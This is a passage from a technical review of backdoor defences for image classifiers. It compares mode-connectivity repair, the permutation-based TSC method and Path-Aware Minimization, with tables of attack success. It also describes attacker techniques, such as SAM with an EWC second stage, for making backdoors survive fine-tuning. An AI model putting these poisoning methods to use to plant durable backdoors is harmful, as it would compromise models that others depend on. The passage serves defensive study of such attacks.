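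| Attack | Before | Fine-tuning only | Curve, identical ends | Curve, one end fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (corner patch) | 100 | 17.2 | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| Trojan (patch derived from the network) | 100 | 71.8 | 41.3 | 53.3 |
| Blend (noise over the whole image) | 100 | 36.6 | 64.3 | 70.7 |
| CL (patch, correct labels) | 99.2 | 75.1 | 33.0 | 42.7 |
| SIG (wave pattern, correct labels) | 99.9 | 9.2 | 1.6 | 7.3 |
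| Refool (reflections, on traffic signs) | 95.2 | 14.4 | 8.8 | 11.0 |

The repair worked well on three attacks and poorly on the other three. On Blend, it did worse than plain fine-tuning. But with 20% of the clean data, it removed nearly all six backdoors.

Peng and colleagues ran the largest set of tests. They gave the defender 5% of the clean data, trained each curve for 200 epochs and took the network at t = 0.4. They call a repair successful if attack success falls below 15%. On CIFAR-10, with a PreAct-ResNet18 and 5% poisoning, the repair succeeded against only one of twelve attacks, BadNets, whose success rate fell from 88.74% to 7.62%. Attack success stayed at 99.01% for Blended and 92.06% for SSBA, which uses sample-specific triggers.

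The next table gives their results for eight attacks on CIFAR-10, with three architectures and 5% poisoning, and on ImageNet100 (a 100-class subset of ImageNet), with a ResNet50 and 1% poisoning. All the CIFAR-10 backdoors started with attack success above 85%.

| Attack | ResNet18 | VGG19 | Inception-v3 | ImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (corner patch) | 7.6 | 55.2 | 70.2 | 99.9 |
| Blended (faint overlay) | 99.0 | 96.6 | 91.6 | 97.6 |
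| SSBA (sample-specific) | 92.1 | 81.8 | 62.7 | 97.7 |
| LF (frequency-tuned pattern) | 97.3 | 1.0 | 22.2 | 99.0 |
| Input-aware (generated per image) | 95.5 | 5.4 | 1.4 | 68.6 |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 20.8 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 25.5 |
| LC (corner checkerboards, correct labels) | 99.9 | 100 | 96.6 | 76.8 |
| SIG (wave pattern, correct labels) | 95.8 | 99.9 | 92.0 | 77.8 |

On ImageNet100, BadNets also remained effective after the repair at 0.5% poisoning, with 99.66% attack success. Three of the attacks on this dataset became more effective after the repair, most of all LC, whose success rate rose from 33% to 77%. On GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs, the repair cut BadNets' success rate to about 4% at poisoning rates from 1% to 10%, but left Blended's at 96% or more and SSBA's at 92% or more.

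Peng and colleagues also repaired image encoders, networks that turn pictures into feature vectors for a later classifier. They used BadEncoder to attack encoders trained without labels, making triggered images produce features like those of the target class. After the repair, attack success was below 8% when the later task was recognising everyday objects or traffic signs, but 34% and 66% when it was recognising house numbers. For CLIP, which matches images to text, attack success stayed between 96% and 100% on all five later tasks. For CTRL, a poisoning attack on encoders, attack success was still between 12% and 53% after the repair.

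### Why the results disagree

Peng and colleagues attribute the failures to the choice of endpoints, because the defender joins the backdoored network to a slightly fine-tuned copy of itself. If both networks lie in the same basin for backdoor loss, a curve between them can stay in that basin. Peng and colleagues' plots for SSBA show low backdoor loss along the whole curve. Zhao and colleagues mostly joined separately trained networks, which would normally lie in different basins. The small linear network above leads to the same expectation.

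Li and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with that account, because their two endpoints were one and the same network. If w is that network and θ the bend, the Bézier formula reduces to

φ(t) = w + 2t(1−t)(θ − w).

This path runs straight from w towards θ, stops halfway and returns. At t = 0.3 it has covered 42% of the distance to θ. The repair is then a kind of fine-tuning that averages the original weights with θ, giving the original a little over half the weight. It still reduced the attack success of BadNets and SIG to below 5%, so a backdoor can disappear without a second basin. Replacing one end of the path with a fine-tuned copy left more of the backdoor on all six attacks.

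Connecting networks from different basins may not be enough to remove a backdoor. Nguyen and Tran describe the repair as a path between two backdoored networks, and their backdoor survived it. If they trained the two networks separately, their result contradicts the basin explanation. Zhao and colleagues used only patches as triggers, so their experiments do not show how a blended or sample-specific backdoor behaves between separately trained networks.

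Joining a single backdoored VGG to a fine-tuned copy of itself repaired it. But fine-tuning the copy on 2,000 images for 100 epochs had already removed its backdoor. Backdoor error therefore had to rise along any path from the original to the copy, so the result provides little evidence about barriers.

The type of trigger clearly affects whether a backdoor survives. Blended triggers survived in almost every test, and Li and colleagues suggest that complicated noise patterns make the connecting path harder to train. But the trigger cannot be the whole explanation, because LF and input-aware backdoors survived in the ResNet18 and almost vanished in the VGG19, while BadNets did the opposite.

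Peng and colleagues also tested SBL-BadNet, which uses the same patch as BadNets but a training method meant to make the backdoor resist later fine-tuning. At 5% poisoning on the ResNet18, attack success after the repair was 91.8% for SBL-BadNet and 7.6% for BadNets. The trigger, architecture and clean data were the same for both, so the difference must come from the weights that the attacker's training reached. More generally, *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, finds that a defence's success depends heavily on architecture and dataset scale.

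The amount of clean data does not explain the conflict between the studies. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues and Peng and colleagues both used 2,500 images, the same number as in Zhao and colleagues' largest set. The amount does matter within a single set-up, as Li and colleagues' results with 20% of the data show. Longer training does not explain the conflict either, since Peng and colleagues trained for twice as long as the other two groups and removed less of the backdoor. Peng and colleagues also did not measure too close to an endpoint, because the bend has nearly its greatest weight at t = 0.4.

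Training may have been too short for CLIP, where each curve had only two passes over about 120,000 images in batches of 32,768, which amounts to a handful of weight updates. However, Peng and colleagues' own method cut attack success to below 6% with the same two passes per curve, though it used more curves.

Another possibility is that the backdoor disappears when clean training has a lot to correct. Peng and colleagues do not propose this, but some of their figures are consistent with it. In the VGG19, clean accuracy rose during the repair for the three backdoors that vanished (input-aware, LF and WaNet) and fell slightly for the five that survived.

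The repair worked against the SIG attack at 10% poisoning but not at 5%. SIG adds the trigger only to images of the target class and keeps their correct labels. CIFAR-10 has ten equal classes, so at 10% poisoning every training image of the target class carries the trigger. The network was trained on no clean images of that class, and its clean accuracy was only 84.5%, about what it would be if it failed on the whole class. The repair had to teach it the class again, and reduced attack success to 1.3%. At 5% poisoning, clean accuracy was already 93.3% before the repair, and attack success was still 95.8% afterward. The LC attack shows the same pattern, with attack success after repair of 12.8% at the higher poisoning rate and 99.9% at the lower one.

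This idea has exceptions too. The ResNet18 with the input-aware backdoor gained 1.4 points of clean accuracy during the repair and kept 95.5% attack success. On ImageNet100, the network with the SBL-BadNet backdoor gained about ten points of clean accuracy and still had roughly 90% attack success.

The disagreement could also come partly from how researchers score networks on the curve. Many image classifiers use batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network using averages stored during training. A network partway along a curve needs new averages because its weights differ from either endpoint's. *DHBE* (2023) reports running the whole test set through the network to recompute them before measuring clean accuracy and attack success. Recomputing the averages on different data, or keeping the old ones, could change both figures even if the weights stayed the same.

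The most direct test of the basin explanation would keep the backdoored network and the clean data fixed and change only the second endpoint. Peng and colleagues' method comes close, since it replaces the fine-tuned copy with one whose neurons are reordered.

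## Permuted copies of a backdoored model

If mode connectivity repair needs endpoints in different basins, a defender with only one backdoored network lacks a suitable second endpoint. Peng and colleagues create one by reordering the neurons of a copy, which moves the copy elsewhere in weight space without changing its function. Their method, Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity (TSC), reduced attack success to below 15% for every backdoor they tested, but also lowered clean accuracy.

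### Matching neurons as badly as possible

Aligning two networks, A and B, starts with running both on the same images. For a given layer, let a_i and b_i be the vectors of neuron activations in A and B on image i. The aligning permutation is the P that minimises

Σ_i ‖a_i − P·b_i‖²

Activation matching, as Ainsworth and colleagues call it, pairs each neuron in A with a neuron in B that responds similarly to the images. Finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity is an assignment problem, which the Hungarian algorithm solves exactly for each layer.

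Peng and colleagues use the backdoored network as both A and B and look for the worst match, the P that maximises

Σ_i ‖a_i − P·a_i‖²

Minimising this sum would achieve nothing, because leaving every neuron in place already gives zero. Reordering a vector does not change its length, so each term equals 2‖a_i‖² − 2a_i·(P·a_i), and the sum is largest when the total dot product between the original and reordered activations is smallest. The worst match therefore tends to move each neuron to the position of one that is active on different images.

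In the two-neuron network that computes |x|, an input of 2 gives activations (2, 0). Swapping the neurons gives (0, 2), at a squared distance of 8 from the original, so the swap is the worst match. The two endpoints in the earlier curve-repair example, a four-neuron linear network, are also permuted copies of each other, since they differ only in the order of the neurons within each pair.

### The procedure

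Each round of TSC has five steps:

1. Copy the current network and reorder the copy's neurons to match the original as badly as possible.
2. Train a quadratic Bézier curve between the network and its permuted copy on clean data, and take the network at t = 0.4.
3. Reorder that network's neurons to match the current network as well as possible.
4. Train another curve on clean data, from the current network to the realigned one, and again take the network at t = 0.4.
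5. Fine-tune the result briefly and use it as the current network in the next round.

For image classifiers, Peng and colleagues run three rounds and train each curve for 200 epochs. They use 5% of the clean training data both to train the curves and to choose the permutations.

The method includes steps 3 and 4 because clean loss also rises on the way to the permuted copy. In Peng and colleagues' plots for SSBA, the sample-specific attack, backdoor loss rises gradually along the curve to the realigned network, and clean loss can be lower at points on the curve than at the realigned network. At t = 0.4, the Bézier formula gives 36% of the weight to the network that started the round, 48% to the bend and 16% to the far endpoint, so each round keeps a substantial share of the old weights.

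### Results

The table gives attack success and clean accuracy, as percentages, before and after three rounds. The CIFAR-10 networks are PreAct-ResNet18s with 5% poisoning, and the ImageNet100 networks are ResNet50s with 1% poisoning.

| Data and attack | Attack success before | After | Clean accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 88.74 | 1.90 | 92.64 | 89.19 |
| CIFAR-10, Blended | 99.61 | 10.53 | 93.66 | 90.14 |
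| CIFAR-10, SSBA | 94.91 | 2.18 | 93.27 | 89.43 |
| CIFAR-10, LF | 98.03 | 3.78 | 93.36 | 88.50 |
| CIFAR-10, Input-aware | 90.20 | 5.07 | 91.51 | 90.40 |
| CIFAR-10, LC | 98.33 | 2.38 | 93.31 | 90.04 |
| CIFAR-10, Narcissus | 90.91 | 14.48 | 93.72 | 91.35 |
| ImageNet100, BadNets | 99.86 | 0.14 | 84.56 | 78.06 |
| ImageNet100, Blended | 98.04 | 6.35 | 84.90 | 75.88 |
| ImageNet100, SSBA | 99.43 | 4.91 | 84.02 | 79.88 |

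Ordinary curve repair had left attack success above 90% for Blended and SSBA on both datasets. Narcissus, which optimises its trigger and keeps the correct labels, came closest to surviving TSC. Attack success also fell below 10% for all eight attacks that Peng and colleagues tried on a VGG19 and an Inception-v3.

When Peng and colleagues applied TSC to networks without a backdoor, clean accuracy still fell by 2.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.9 on ImageNet100, so some of the lost accuracy is unrelated to backdoors. The choice of clean data also matters. They repaired CLIP, an image-and-text model, using everyday photographs from MS-COCO, and tested it without further training on the test categories. Its accuracy fell from 70% to 42% on CIFAR-10 but rose from 71% to 75% on VOC2007, whose photographs look more like those in MS-COCO.

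One round was not enough to remove the SSBA backdoor. The number of rounds needed depended on the poisoning rate. At 10% poisoning on CIFAR-10, one or two rounds could remove backdoors such as BadNets and LC, but at 1% it took three rounds to remove every backdoor. Backdoors were easier to remove from image encoders, where a single round at t = 0.2 worked against one BadEncoder backdoor.

### How much the permutation explains

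The fairest comparison with ordinary repair uses only the first curve of the first round. Both methods start from the same backdoored network and train one curve for 200 epochs on the same amount of clean data, but ordinary repair connects the network to a fine-tuned copy, while the other method connects it to a permuted copy. For SSBA, backdoor loss stayed low along the whole curve to the fine-tuned copy but rose sharply along the curve to the permuted copy. This supports Peng and colleagues' view that ordinary repair fails when both endpoints lie in the same basin.

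However, clean accuracy also fell faster on the way to the permuted copy. That fits the other explanation for the mixed results of curve repair, that a backdoor disappears when clean training has a lot to correct. A useful control would be to damage the backdoored network equally in another way, such as by adding random noise to its weights, and then retrain it on the same clean images. If the backdoor disappeared there too, the permutation would matter only because it damages the network.

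The final results are harder to interpret because Peng and colleagues compared three rounds of TSC, which train six curves for 1,200 epochs in total, with a single ordinary curve trained for 200 epochs. Repeating ordinary repair six times would show how much of the difference comes from the extra training.

### The theorem about upper bounds

Peng and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. They rewrite the Bézier curve between networks A and B as

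φ(t) = (1−t)·A + t·B + 2t(1−t)·D,

where D is the displacement of the bend from the midpoint of A and B. Their Theorem 4.2 compares this curve with one from A to a third network, C. Suppose that, in every layer, B's activations on some dataset are at least as close to A's as C's are. The theorem then gives upper bounds on the average loss along the two curves, and the bound for the curve to B is no higher than the bound for the curve to C.

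The theorem has three further assumptions:

- The activation function and the loss are Lipschitz continuous, which means that their outputs change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in their inputs. ReLU satisfies this with a multiple of 1.
- B and C have weights of equal norm in each layer, where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared weights. This holds automatically for permuted copies, because reordering the weights does not change the sum.
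- The displacements D of the two curves also have equal norms in each layer. Training determines these displacements, and nothing forces them to be equal.

In the four-neuron linear network, for example, clean training moves the bend away from the midpoint when the endpoints are permuted copies, but should leave it there when they are identical. This breaks the third assumption, but a larger displacement for permuted copies only raises the bound that was already higher.

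The proof works through the network layer by layer. In the first layer, it bounds how far the activations at φ(t) are from those of A:

distance ≤ t·M₁ + 2t(1−t)·‖D₁‖·‖x‖

Here M₁ is the distance between the endpoints' first-layer activations on the input x, and D₁ is the part of D in that layer. Each later layer multiplies the bound by the size of its weights and adds similar terms. A larger gap between the endpoints therefore gives a larger bound on the final loss.

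Corollary 4.3 applies this to permutations. The bound is lowest when the second endpoint is aligned with the first, higher or equal when its neurons keep their order, and highest when they match the first endpoint's neurons as badly as possible. *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment* (2020) has a similar theorem, but Peng and colleagues point out that its proof covers only straight lines.

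None of this proves that the permutation raises backdoor loss, because a curve with a higher upper bound can still have a lower loss. For example, one curve could have a loss of 2 and a bound of 5, while another has a loss of 1 and a bound of 10. Bounds of this type are likely to be very loose in deep networks. If each layer multiplied the bound by 3, eighteen layers would multiply it by about 390 million. The theorem also covers only plain feedforward networks, while most of the experiments use ResNets, which have connections that skip layers.

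The corollary raises the bound on clean loss in the same way, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't explain why the backdoor disappears while performance on the clean task remains. This probably happens because the curve is trained only on clean images.

The theorem applies to backdoor loss only if the ordering of activation distances holds on triggered images, but the defender chooses the permutation using clean images. This doesn't matter when comparing the permuted copy with an identical copy, whose activation distance is zero on any data. But ordinary repair uses a fine-tuned copy, for which neither the ordering on triggered images nor the equality of weight norms is guaranteed.

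Peng and colleagues' test of an adaptive attacker shows that backdoor loss need not rise between a network and its permuted copy. The attacker permutes a copy of the backdoored network and trains a curve between the two on a mixture of clean and poisoned data, adjusting both endpoints as well as the bend. For BadNets, backdoor loss was low along the entire curve. The attacker then released one endpoint, and TSC still reduced attack success from 91.26% to 2.07%. The defender's curve passed through a region of much higher backdoor loss, partly because it was trained only on clean images and perhaps also because the defender's permutation led to a different endpoint. Zhao and colleagues' experiment with a similar attacker had the same outcome.

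### A different basin does not make a network clean

The permuted copy has exactly the same clean accuracy and attack success rate as the original, so both networks are backdoored. There can still be a loss barrier on the straight line between them. A barrier between two networks therefore does not show that one is clean and the other backdoored.

Such barriers between copies are common. Entezari and colleagues trained more than 3,000 networks and found that barriers between random reorderings of a single network's neurons were similar in height to barriers between separately trained networks. This held across architectures, datasets, widths and depths. Barrier height depends on the architecture. On CIFAR-10, the barrier between separately trained networks was 0.31 for a two-layer convolutional network and 0.90 for a ResNet-18. None of these networks had a backdoor.

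In some networks, even a curved path between two permuted copies must raise the loss. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* studies linear networks of the form f(x) = W₂W₁x with square, invertible weight matrices. A perfect solution must have W₂W₁ equal to a fixed invertible matrix. Swapping two hidden neurons swaps two rows of W₁ and flips the sign of its determinant. Any continuous path between the two copies therefore crosses a point where the determinant is zero, and W₂W₁ is not invertible there, so the loss is above zero. The two copies compute the same function but lie in disconnected parts of the zero-loss set. Larger networks usually have spare neurons that let a curve avoid this problem.

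TSC may also provide an example of the opposite case, where a backdoored and a repaired network share a basin. The permuted copy keeps the whole backdoor in its new location, while the repaired network ends up with its neurons in roughly the original order. Peng and colleagues describe the realignment step as a return to the original network's basin for clean loss.

A claim that clean and backdoored networks occupy separate regions should therefore use the barrier that remains after the best reordering:

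aligned barrier(w₁, w₂) = min over permutations π of barrier(w₁, π(w₂))

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two networks must rely on different features of the input if no straight low-loss path joins them "up to architectural symmetries". Without that phrase, a permuted copy would refute the conjecture, since it relies on the same features as the original.

Reordering neurons does not change a network's function, so aligning a clean network with a backdoored one cannot remove the difference in their backdoor loss. Alignment can show whether the two share a basin for clean loss. Aligning two backdoored networks could also show whether they share a basin for backdoor loss.

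### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have trained clean and backdoored networks separately, aligned them and measured clean and backdoor loss along the straight line between them. The closest is Lubana and colleagues' comparison of ResNet-18s trained with and without label-revealing boxes, where a barrier remained after activation matching. But alignment often leaves a barrier in deep networks for another reason. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues found that activations vary much less in an interpolated network than in its endpoints. Their REPAIR correction rescales the activations, and adding it to alignment reduced the barrier by 90% for ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10.

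An experiment by Ainsworth and colleagues suggests that a clean and a backdoored network could be aligned. They trained two ResNet-20s on different parts of CIFAR-100. One training set drew 80% of its images from the first fifty classes, and the other drew 80% from the last fifty. After alignment, a network interpolated between the two had lower test loss on the combined data than either original network, although its accuracy was not higher. A poisoned dataset differs much less from its clean version, usually in at most a tenth of the images.

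The choice of matching method could affect the result. Neurons that respond only to the trigger are inactive on clean images, so activation matching on those images can't reliably match them. Including triggered images would help. Another option is Ainsworth and colleagues' weight matching, which compares the weights directly and needs no data. Finding the best permutation this way is computationally intractable in general, so the algorithm improves one layer's permutation at a time until the match stops getting better.

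A fair version of the experiment would train several clean and several backdoored networks with the same architecture, and compare clean–clean, backdoored–backdoored and clean–backdoored pairs. All the networks should have the same width, because *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity* (Zhan, Li and Wu) shows that the barrier in two-layer ReLU networks depends on width even after alignment. The width should also be large enough for pairs of clean networks to connect without a barrier, or an effect of the backdoor would be hard to see.

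Aligning networks in pairs is not enough to support claims about whole groups of networks. *Model Merging* (2026) notes that most permutation methods align one network to a chosen reference, and that two networks aligned to the same reference may not be aligned with each other. For all clean networks, or all backdoored ones, to share a single region, each network would need one reordering that works with all the others in its group.

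If clean–backdoored pairs had no higher barrier in clean loss than clean–clean pairs, that would be good evidence that a backdoor does not move a network out of the clean basin. A higher barrier would suggest separate regions but could not prove it, because the search may have missed a permutation that removes the barrier. Finding one such permutation would show that the two networks share a basin once one of them is permuted. Ainsworth and colleagues consider the one-basin conjecture essentially impossible to disprove for networks of realistic width, because there are far too many permutations to check.

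## Straight lines between backdoored and repaired models

Most repairs prune or fine-tune the backdoored network's own weights, so a straight line between the backdoored and purified models is a fair test even if the two are not aligned first.

### The curves

Min and colleagues drew these lines for several repairs. With W₀ for the backdoored weights and W₁ for the purified weights, they measured backdoor error on triggered test images for the networks

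W(t) = (1 − t)·W₀ + t·W₁, for t from 0 to 1.

A defender could use five of the six repairs. ANP prunes suspicious neurons. I-BAU, FT-SAM and FST are forms of fine-tuning. BTI-DBF reconstructs the trigger and trains the network to ignore it. The sixth repair, which Min and colleagues call exact purification, is idealised because it requires the defender to know the real trigger. It fine-tunes the network on triggered images with their correct labels.

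All the purified models had high backdoor error, which fell to almost zero along the straight line to the backdoored model. With true-trigger repair, it stayed high until t fell to about 0.2, where the backdoored model supplies 80% of the weight. Once t fell below 0.5, attack success was above 20% with the other repairs but still 2% or less with true-trigger repair. These results are averages over four attacks (BadNets, Blended, SSBA and LC). Min and colleagues compared the models on CIFAR-10 with three architectures, and on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class image collection.

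They also drew straight lines from the true-trigger repair to each of the other purified models, and backdoor error was high along every line. They conclude that backdoored and purified models lie in two distinct basins, and that models purified in different ways lie in the same basin.

### Do the models lie in separate basins?

The barrier height cannot support this conclusion. It is the maximum error along the path minus the mean error of the endpoints, so it must be high when the endpoints' backdoor errors differ this much. In the ResNet-18s with 5% poisoning, backdoor error averaged 0.9% before repair and 98.7% after true-trigger repair, so any path between them would have a barrier height between 48.9 and 50.2 percentage points.

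The excess over the chord depends on the shape of the curve. For true-trigger repair, backdoor error is still close to 98% at t = 0.2 and the chord is at about 20%, so the excess is nearly 80 points. For an ordinary repair with 20% attack success at t = 0.5, the excess at that point is about 30 points. But, as in the two-weight example, this difference only reflects where along the line the backdoor returns.

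The lines between purified models have the opposite problem, because a barrier there is almost impossible. Average backdoor error was 99.3% after FST and 98.7% after true-trigger repair, which gives a mean of 99.0%. Error cannot exceed 100%, so the barrier can be at most one point, too small to count as a barrier by Frankle and colleagues' threshold. The backdoor could have reappeared along the lines between two purified models, and it's useful to know that it did not. But any two networks without the backdoor have high backdoor error, including unrelated clean networks.

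A basin is a region of low loss. Purified models have high backdoor error, so when loss is measured by that error, they lie outside the backdoored model's basin, not in a second one. A better standard for comparing them comes from research on unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of chosen training data from a trained network. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) counts two unlearned models as connected if, along the path between them, loss stays low on the retained data and high on the forgotten data. Applying this standard to purified models would mean plotting clean error as well as backdoor error.

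Min and colleagues plotted clean error along the line between the backdoored and purified models and found almost no barrier, so by the usual definition these models share a basin for clean error. Pham, Ta and colleagues (2024) found the same in *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* when they interpolated between BadNets-backdoored ResNet-18s and fine-tuned versions of them, on CIFAR-10 and the GTSRB traffic signs. Clean loss and accuracy stayed level along the line, while backdoor loss rose gradually and attack success fell to nearly zero.

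So ordinary fine-tuning seems to move a network across a region of low clean loss, from a part where the backdoor works to a part where it doesn't. Both groups' results can be explained without a ridge between the two parts.

### How quickly the backdoor comes back

The shape of the curves may still matter, because it could show how easily an attacker can undo a repair. Min and colleagues tested this by retraining purified models for five epochs on 1,000 images, all clean except for five poisoned images for BadNets, one for Blended, ten for SSBA and two for LC. Models repaired with ANP and FST, which Min and colleagues consider state of the art, regained about 82% and 85% attack success on average.

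The table gives the percentage attack success rate after retraining for ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning. Before retraining, the rate was below 6% in every case.

| Network | BadNets | Blended | SSBA | LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, never backdoored | 0.2 | 8.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| True-trigger repair | 1.1 | 4.9 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| ANP | 100 | 54.9 | 82.7 | 97.9 |
| I-BAU | 100 | 100 | 94.0 | 99.3 |
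| FT-SAM | 100 | 78.9 | 72.2 | 97.9 |
| FST | 100 | 99.9 | 85.5 | 90.4 |
| BTI-DBF | 100 | 99.8 | 68.6 | 100 |

The clean network is an important control because any network can learn a backdoor from enough poisoned images. Min and colleagues report that ten BadNets images would have been enough to raise the clean network's attack success significantly. The test therefore measures how fast a network learns the backdoor compared with one that never had it. By that measure, the ordinary repairs left much of the backdoor in place.

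The contrast is slightly less uniform in other settings. In a ResNet-50, the BadNets backdoor recovered to only 18% after I-BAU. In a ResNet-18 with 1% poisoning, the Blended backdoor stayed below 1% after ANP.

Min and colleagues attribute the results to distance from the backdoored model. In their account, ordinary repairs stop soon after attack success becomes low, while the network is still close to that model, and true-trigger repair moves it much further away. The two-weight classifier from earlier illustrates how the curves relate to this explanation. Its logit on a triggered image changes linearly along any straight line, and the backdoor works when the logit is positive. The backdoored model's logit is 3. If a repair lowers it to −1, the backdoor returns when t falls below 0.75. If the repair lowers it to −3, the clean model's value, the backdoor returns below 0.5. For the backdoor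 to return only below 0.2, the repair has to lower the logit to −12.

In this model, a late return means that the repair has pushed the triggered logit far past zero. True-trigger repair should do this because it trains directly on triggered images. This could explain both its curve and its resistance to retraining, even if it does not move the weights unusually far. The value of t is a fraction of the distance between two models, so two repairs with identical curves could be at very different distances from the backdoored model. Retraining would then have further to go from one than from the other.

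### Path-Aware Minimization

Min and colleagues used their account to design a repair, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM). A defender doesn't have the real trigger, so PAM uses BTI-DBF's reconstructed triggers, placed on images with their correct labels, along with ordinary clean images. The repair starts at the backdoored weights W₀. At each step it takes the current weights W, moves a fixed distance ρ back towards W₀, and computes the gradient there:

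W̃ = W + ρ·(W₀ − W)/‖W₀ − W‖

W ← W − η·∇L(W̃)

Here L is the loss on the clean and reconstructed images, and η is the learning rate. The gradient comes from W̃, but the update applies to W. Early in training, while W is within ρ of W₀, W̃ lies on the opposite side of W₀ from W.

The two-weight classifier shows the effect of the displaced gradient. If we hold w₁ at 3 and repair the model on correctly labelled triggered images from class −1, the triggered logit at (3, 0) is −3 and the gradient for w₂ is only 0.047, so ordinary training has almost stopped. With ρ = 2, PAM computes the gradient at (3, 2), where the logit is −1 and the gradient is 0.27, nearly six times as large. PAM's gradient falls to 0.047 only when w₂ reaches −2. In effect, PAM trains the network to stay repaired even after moving a distance ρ back towards the backdoored model.

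On the ResNet-18s with 5% poisoning, PAM lowered average attack success from 99.09% to 2.24%, and retraining raised it only to 4.55%. With true-trigger repair, retraining raised attack success from 1.34% to 2.22%. PAM reduced average clean accuracy from 94.6% to 92.7%. On Tiny-ImageNet, it reduced accuracy more, by about five points, and attack success after retraining averaged 7.5%.

PAM's interpolation curves resemble those of true-trigger repair. The best evidence that position matters comes from varying ρ, which Min and colleagues did for all four attacks. These are their figures for Blended, in per cent:

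| ρ | Clean accuracy after repair | Attack success after repair | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.0 | 6.3 | 33.3 |
| 0.3 | 93.6 | 2.1 | 10.1 |
| 0.5 | 93.3 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.7 | 92.1 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.9 | 92.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

With a larger ρ, the backdoor returned later along the line and was harder to restore by retraining. Raising ρ from 0.3 to 0.5 hardly changed attack success before retraining, but lowered attack success after retraining from 10.1% to 2.7%. Low attack success in a purified model is therefore a poor indicator of how durable the repair is.

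The direction of the displacement matters too. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) also computes its gradient at a displaced point, but the displacement is in the direction that increases the loss fastest. When Min and colleagues retrained using SAM with the same reconstructed triggers, the four attacks had success rates of 92% to 100%, compared with 3% to 8% for PAM.

PAM did less well in a later test by another group. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applied it to ten attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. Average attack success was 12.9% after the repair and 45.2% after retraining. PAM was still the most durable of the five earlier repairs they retrained, but attack success after retraining reached 82.5% for Refool, 72.7% for Narcissus and 69.6% for SIG. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the reconstructed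 triggers, which are poor for attacks whose features overlap with those of clean images.

That explanation is less convincing for BadNets, whose trigger is a simple patch. Its attack success after PAM and retraining was 58.1% in Zhu and colleagues' test and 3.9% in Min and colleagues'. The backdoored networks also differed, with about 90% clean accuracy in the later test and 94% in the original. The choice of ρ could be another cause. Min and colleagues used 0.5 for Blended and SSBA and 0.9 for BadNets and LC, but a defender doesn't know which attack to expect. They suggest choosing ρ so that clean accuracy stays above a set level, such as 92%.

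Zhu and colleagues also found that true-trigger repair does not always last. After retraining, attack success averaged 10.0% and was at or near zero for most attacks, but it returned to 70.8% for Refool. Retraining can therefore quickly restore a backdoor even when the repair used the real trigger and correct labels.

### Backdoors trained to survive fine-tuning

An attacker who controls training can also choose where the backdoored model starts. Pham and colleagues do this in two stages. They first train on clean and poisoned images using SAM, which steers training toward flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. They then imitate the defender's later fine-tuning by training on clean images at a low learning rate, usually with a penalty for changing weights that matter to what the network has already learned.

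When Pham and colleagues fine-tuned the resulting BadNets networks and interpolated as before, attack success stayed high and backdoor loss stayed low along the whole line, while clean accuracy rose slightly. Here the backdoored and fine-tuned models share a basin for both clean loss and backdoor loss. The same training method produced SBL-BadNet, which survived ordinary curve repair in Peng and colleagues' tests.

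Pham and colleagues attribute the effect to the flat region, but in their ablations flatness accounts for only part of it. The table shows attack success, in per cent, after four kinds of fine-tuning for BadNets in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The version of the second stage shown uses elastic weight consolidation (EWC) as its penalty.

| Attacker's training | Fine-tuning, rate 0.005 | Fine-tuning, rate 0.01 | NAD | FT-SAM |
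|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.1 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| SAM only | 28.6 | 3.1 | 0.7 | 100 |
| Second stage only | 96.3 | 40.5 | 80.0 | 6.1 |
| Both | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

SAM alone protected the backdoor only against FT-SAM, the defence that also uses SAM. The second stage alone protected it fairly well against the other three defences but hardly at all against FT-SAM. The backdoor survived all four defences only when SAM and the second stage were used together.

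A simpler possible explanation for a flat line is that fine-tuning barely moves the network. The two ends of the line would then be nearly the same network, and attack success would stay high between them however narrow the backdoored region is. After the second stage, the network has already trained on clean images, so more of them give it little to correct. Pham and colleagues measured much smaller gradients early in fine-tuning than for ordinary backdoored networks. Measuring the distance between the two networks would help to separate these explanations, as would moving both kinds of backdoored network the same distance.

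The region has limits, and a high learning rate in the attacker's second stage can push the model outside it. At rates up to 0.005, attack success stayed at 100%, even after the defender's fine-tuning. At 0.01, the second stage itself reduced attack success to 7% without the EWC penalty. With the penalty, attack success remained at 82%, but clean accuracy fell to 85%.

### How far the weights move, and which ones

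If a repaired model's position in weight space protects the repair, its distance from the backdoored model should predict how well the repair lasts. The most direct tests come from research on unlearning rather than backdoors. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and then tried to make them forget 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. Several methods lowered accuracy on those pictures to about 50%, the same as a network trained without them. Fine-tuning on only the rest of the training set then brought accuracy on the forgotten pictures back to nearly 100%, while the network that had never been trained on them stayed at 50%.

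Unlearning methods that left the weights close to the original were generally the easiest to reverse. Siddiqui and colleagues also interpolated between the original and unlearned networks. They found no barrier for SCRUB, which was easy to reverse, but found one for methods that resisted reversal somewhat. Weight distance predicted how easily a method could be reversed more reliably than the presence of a barrier did.

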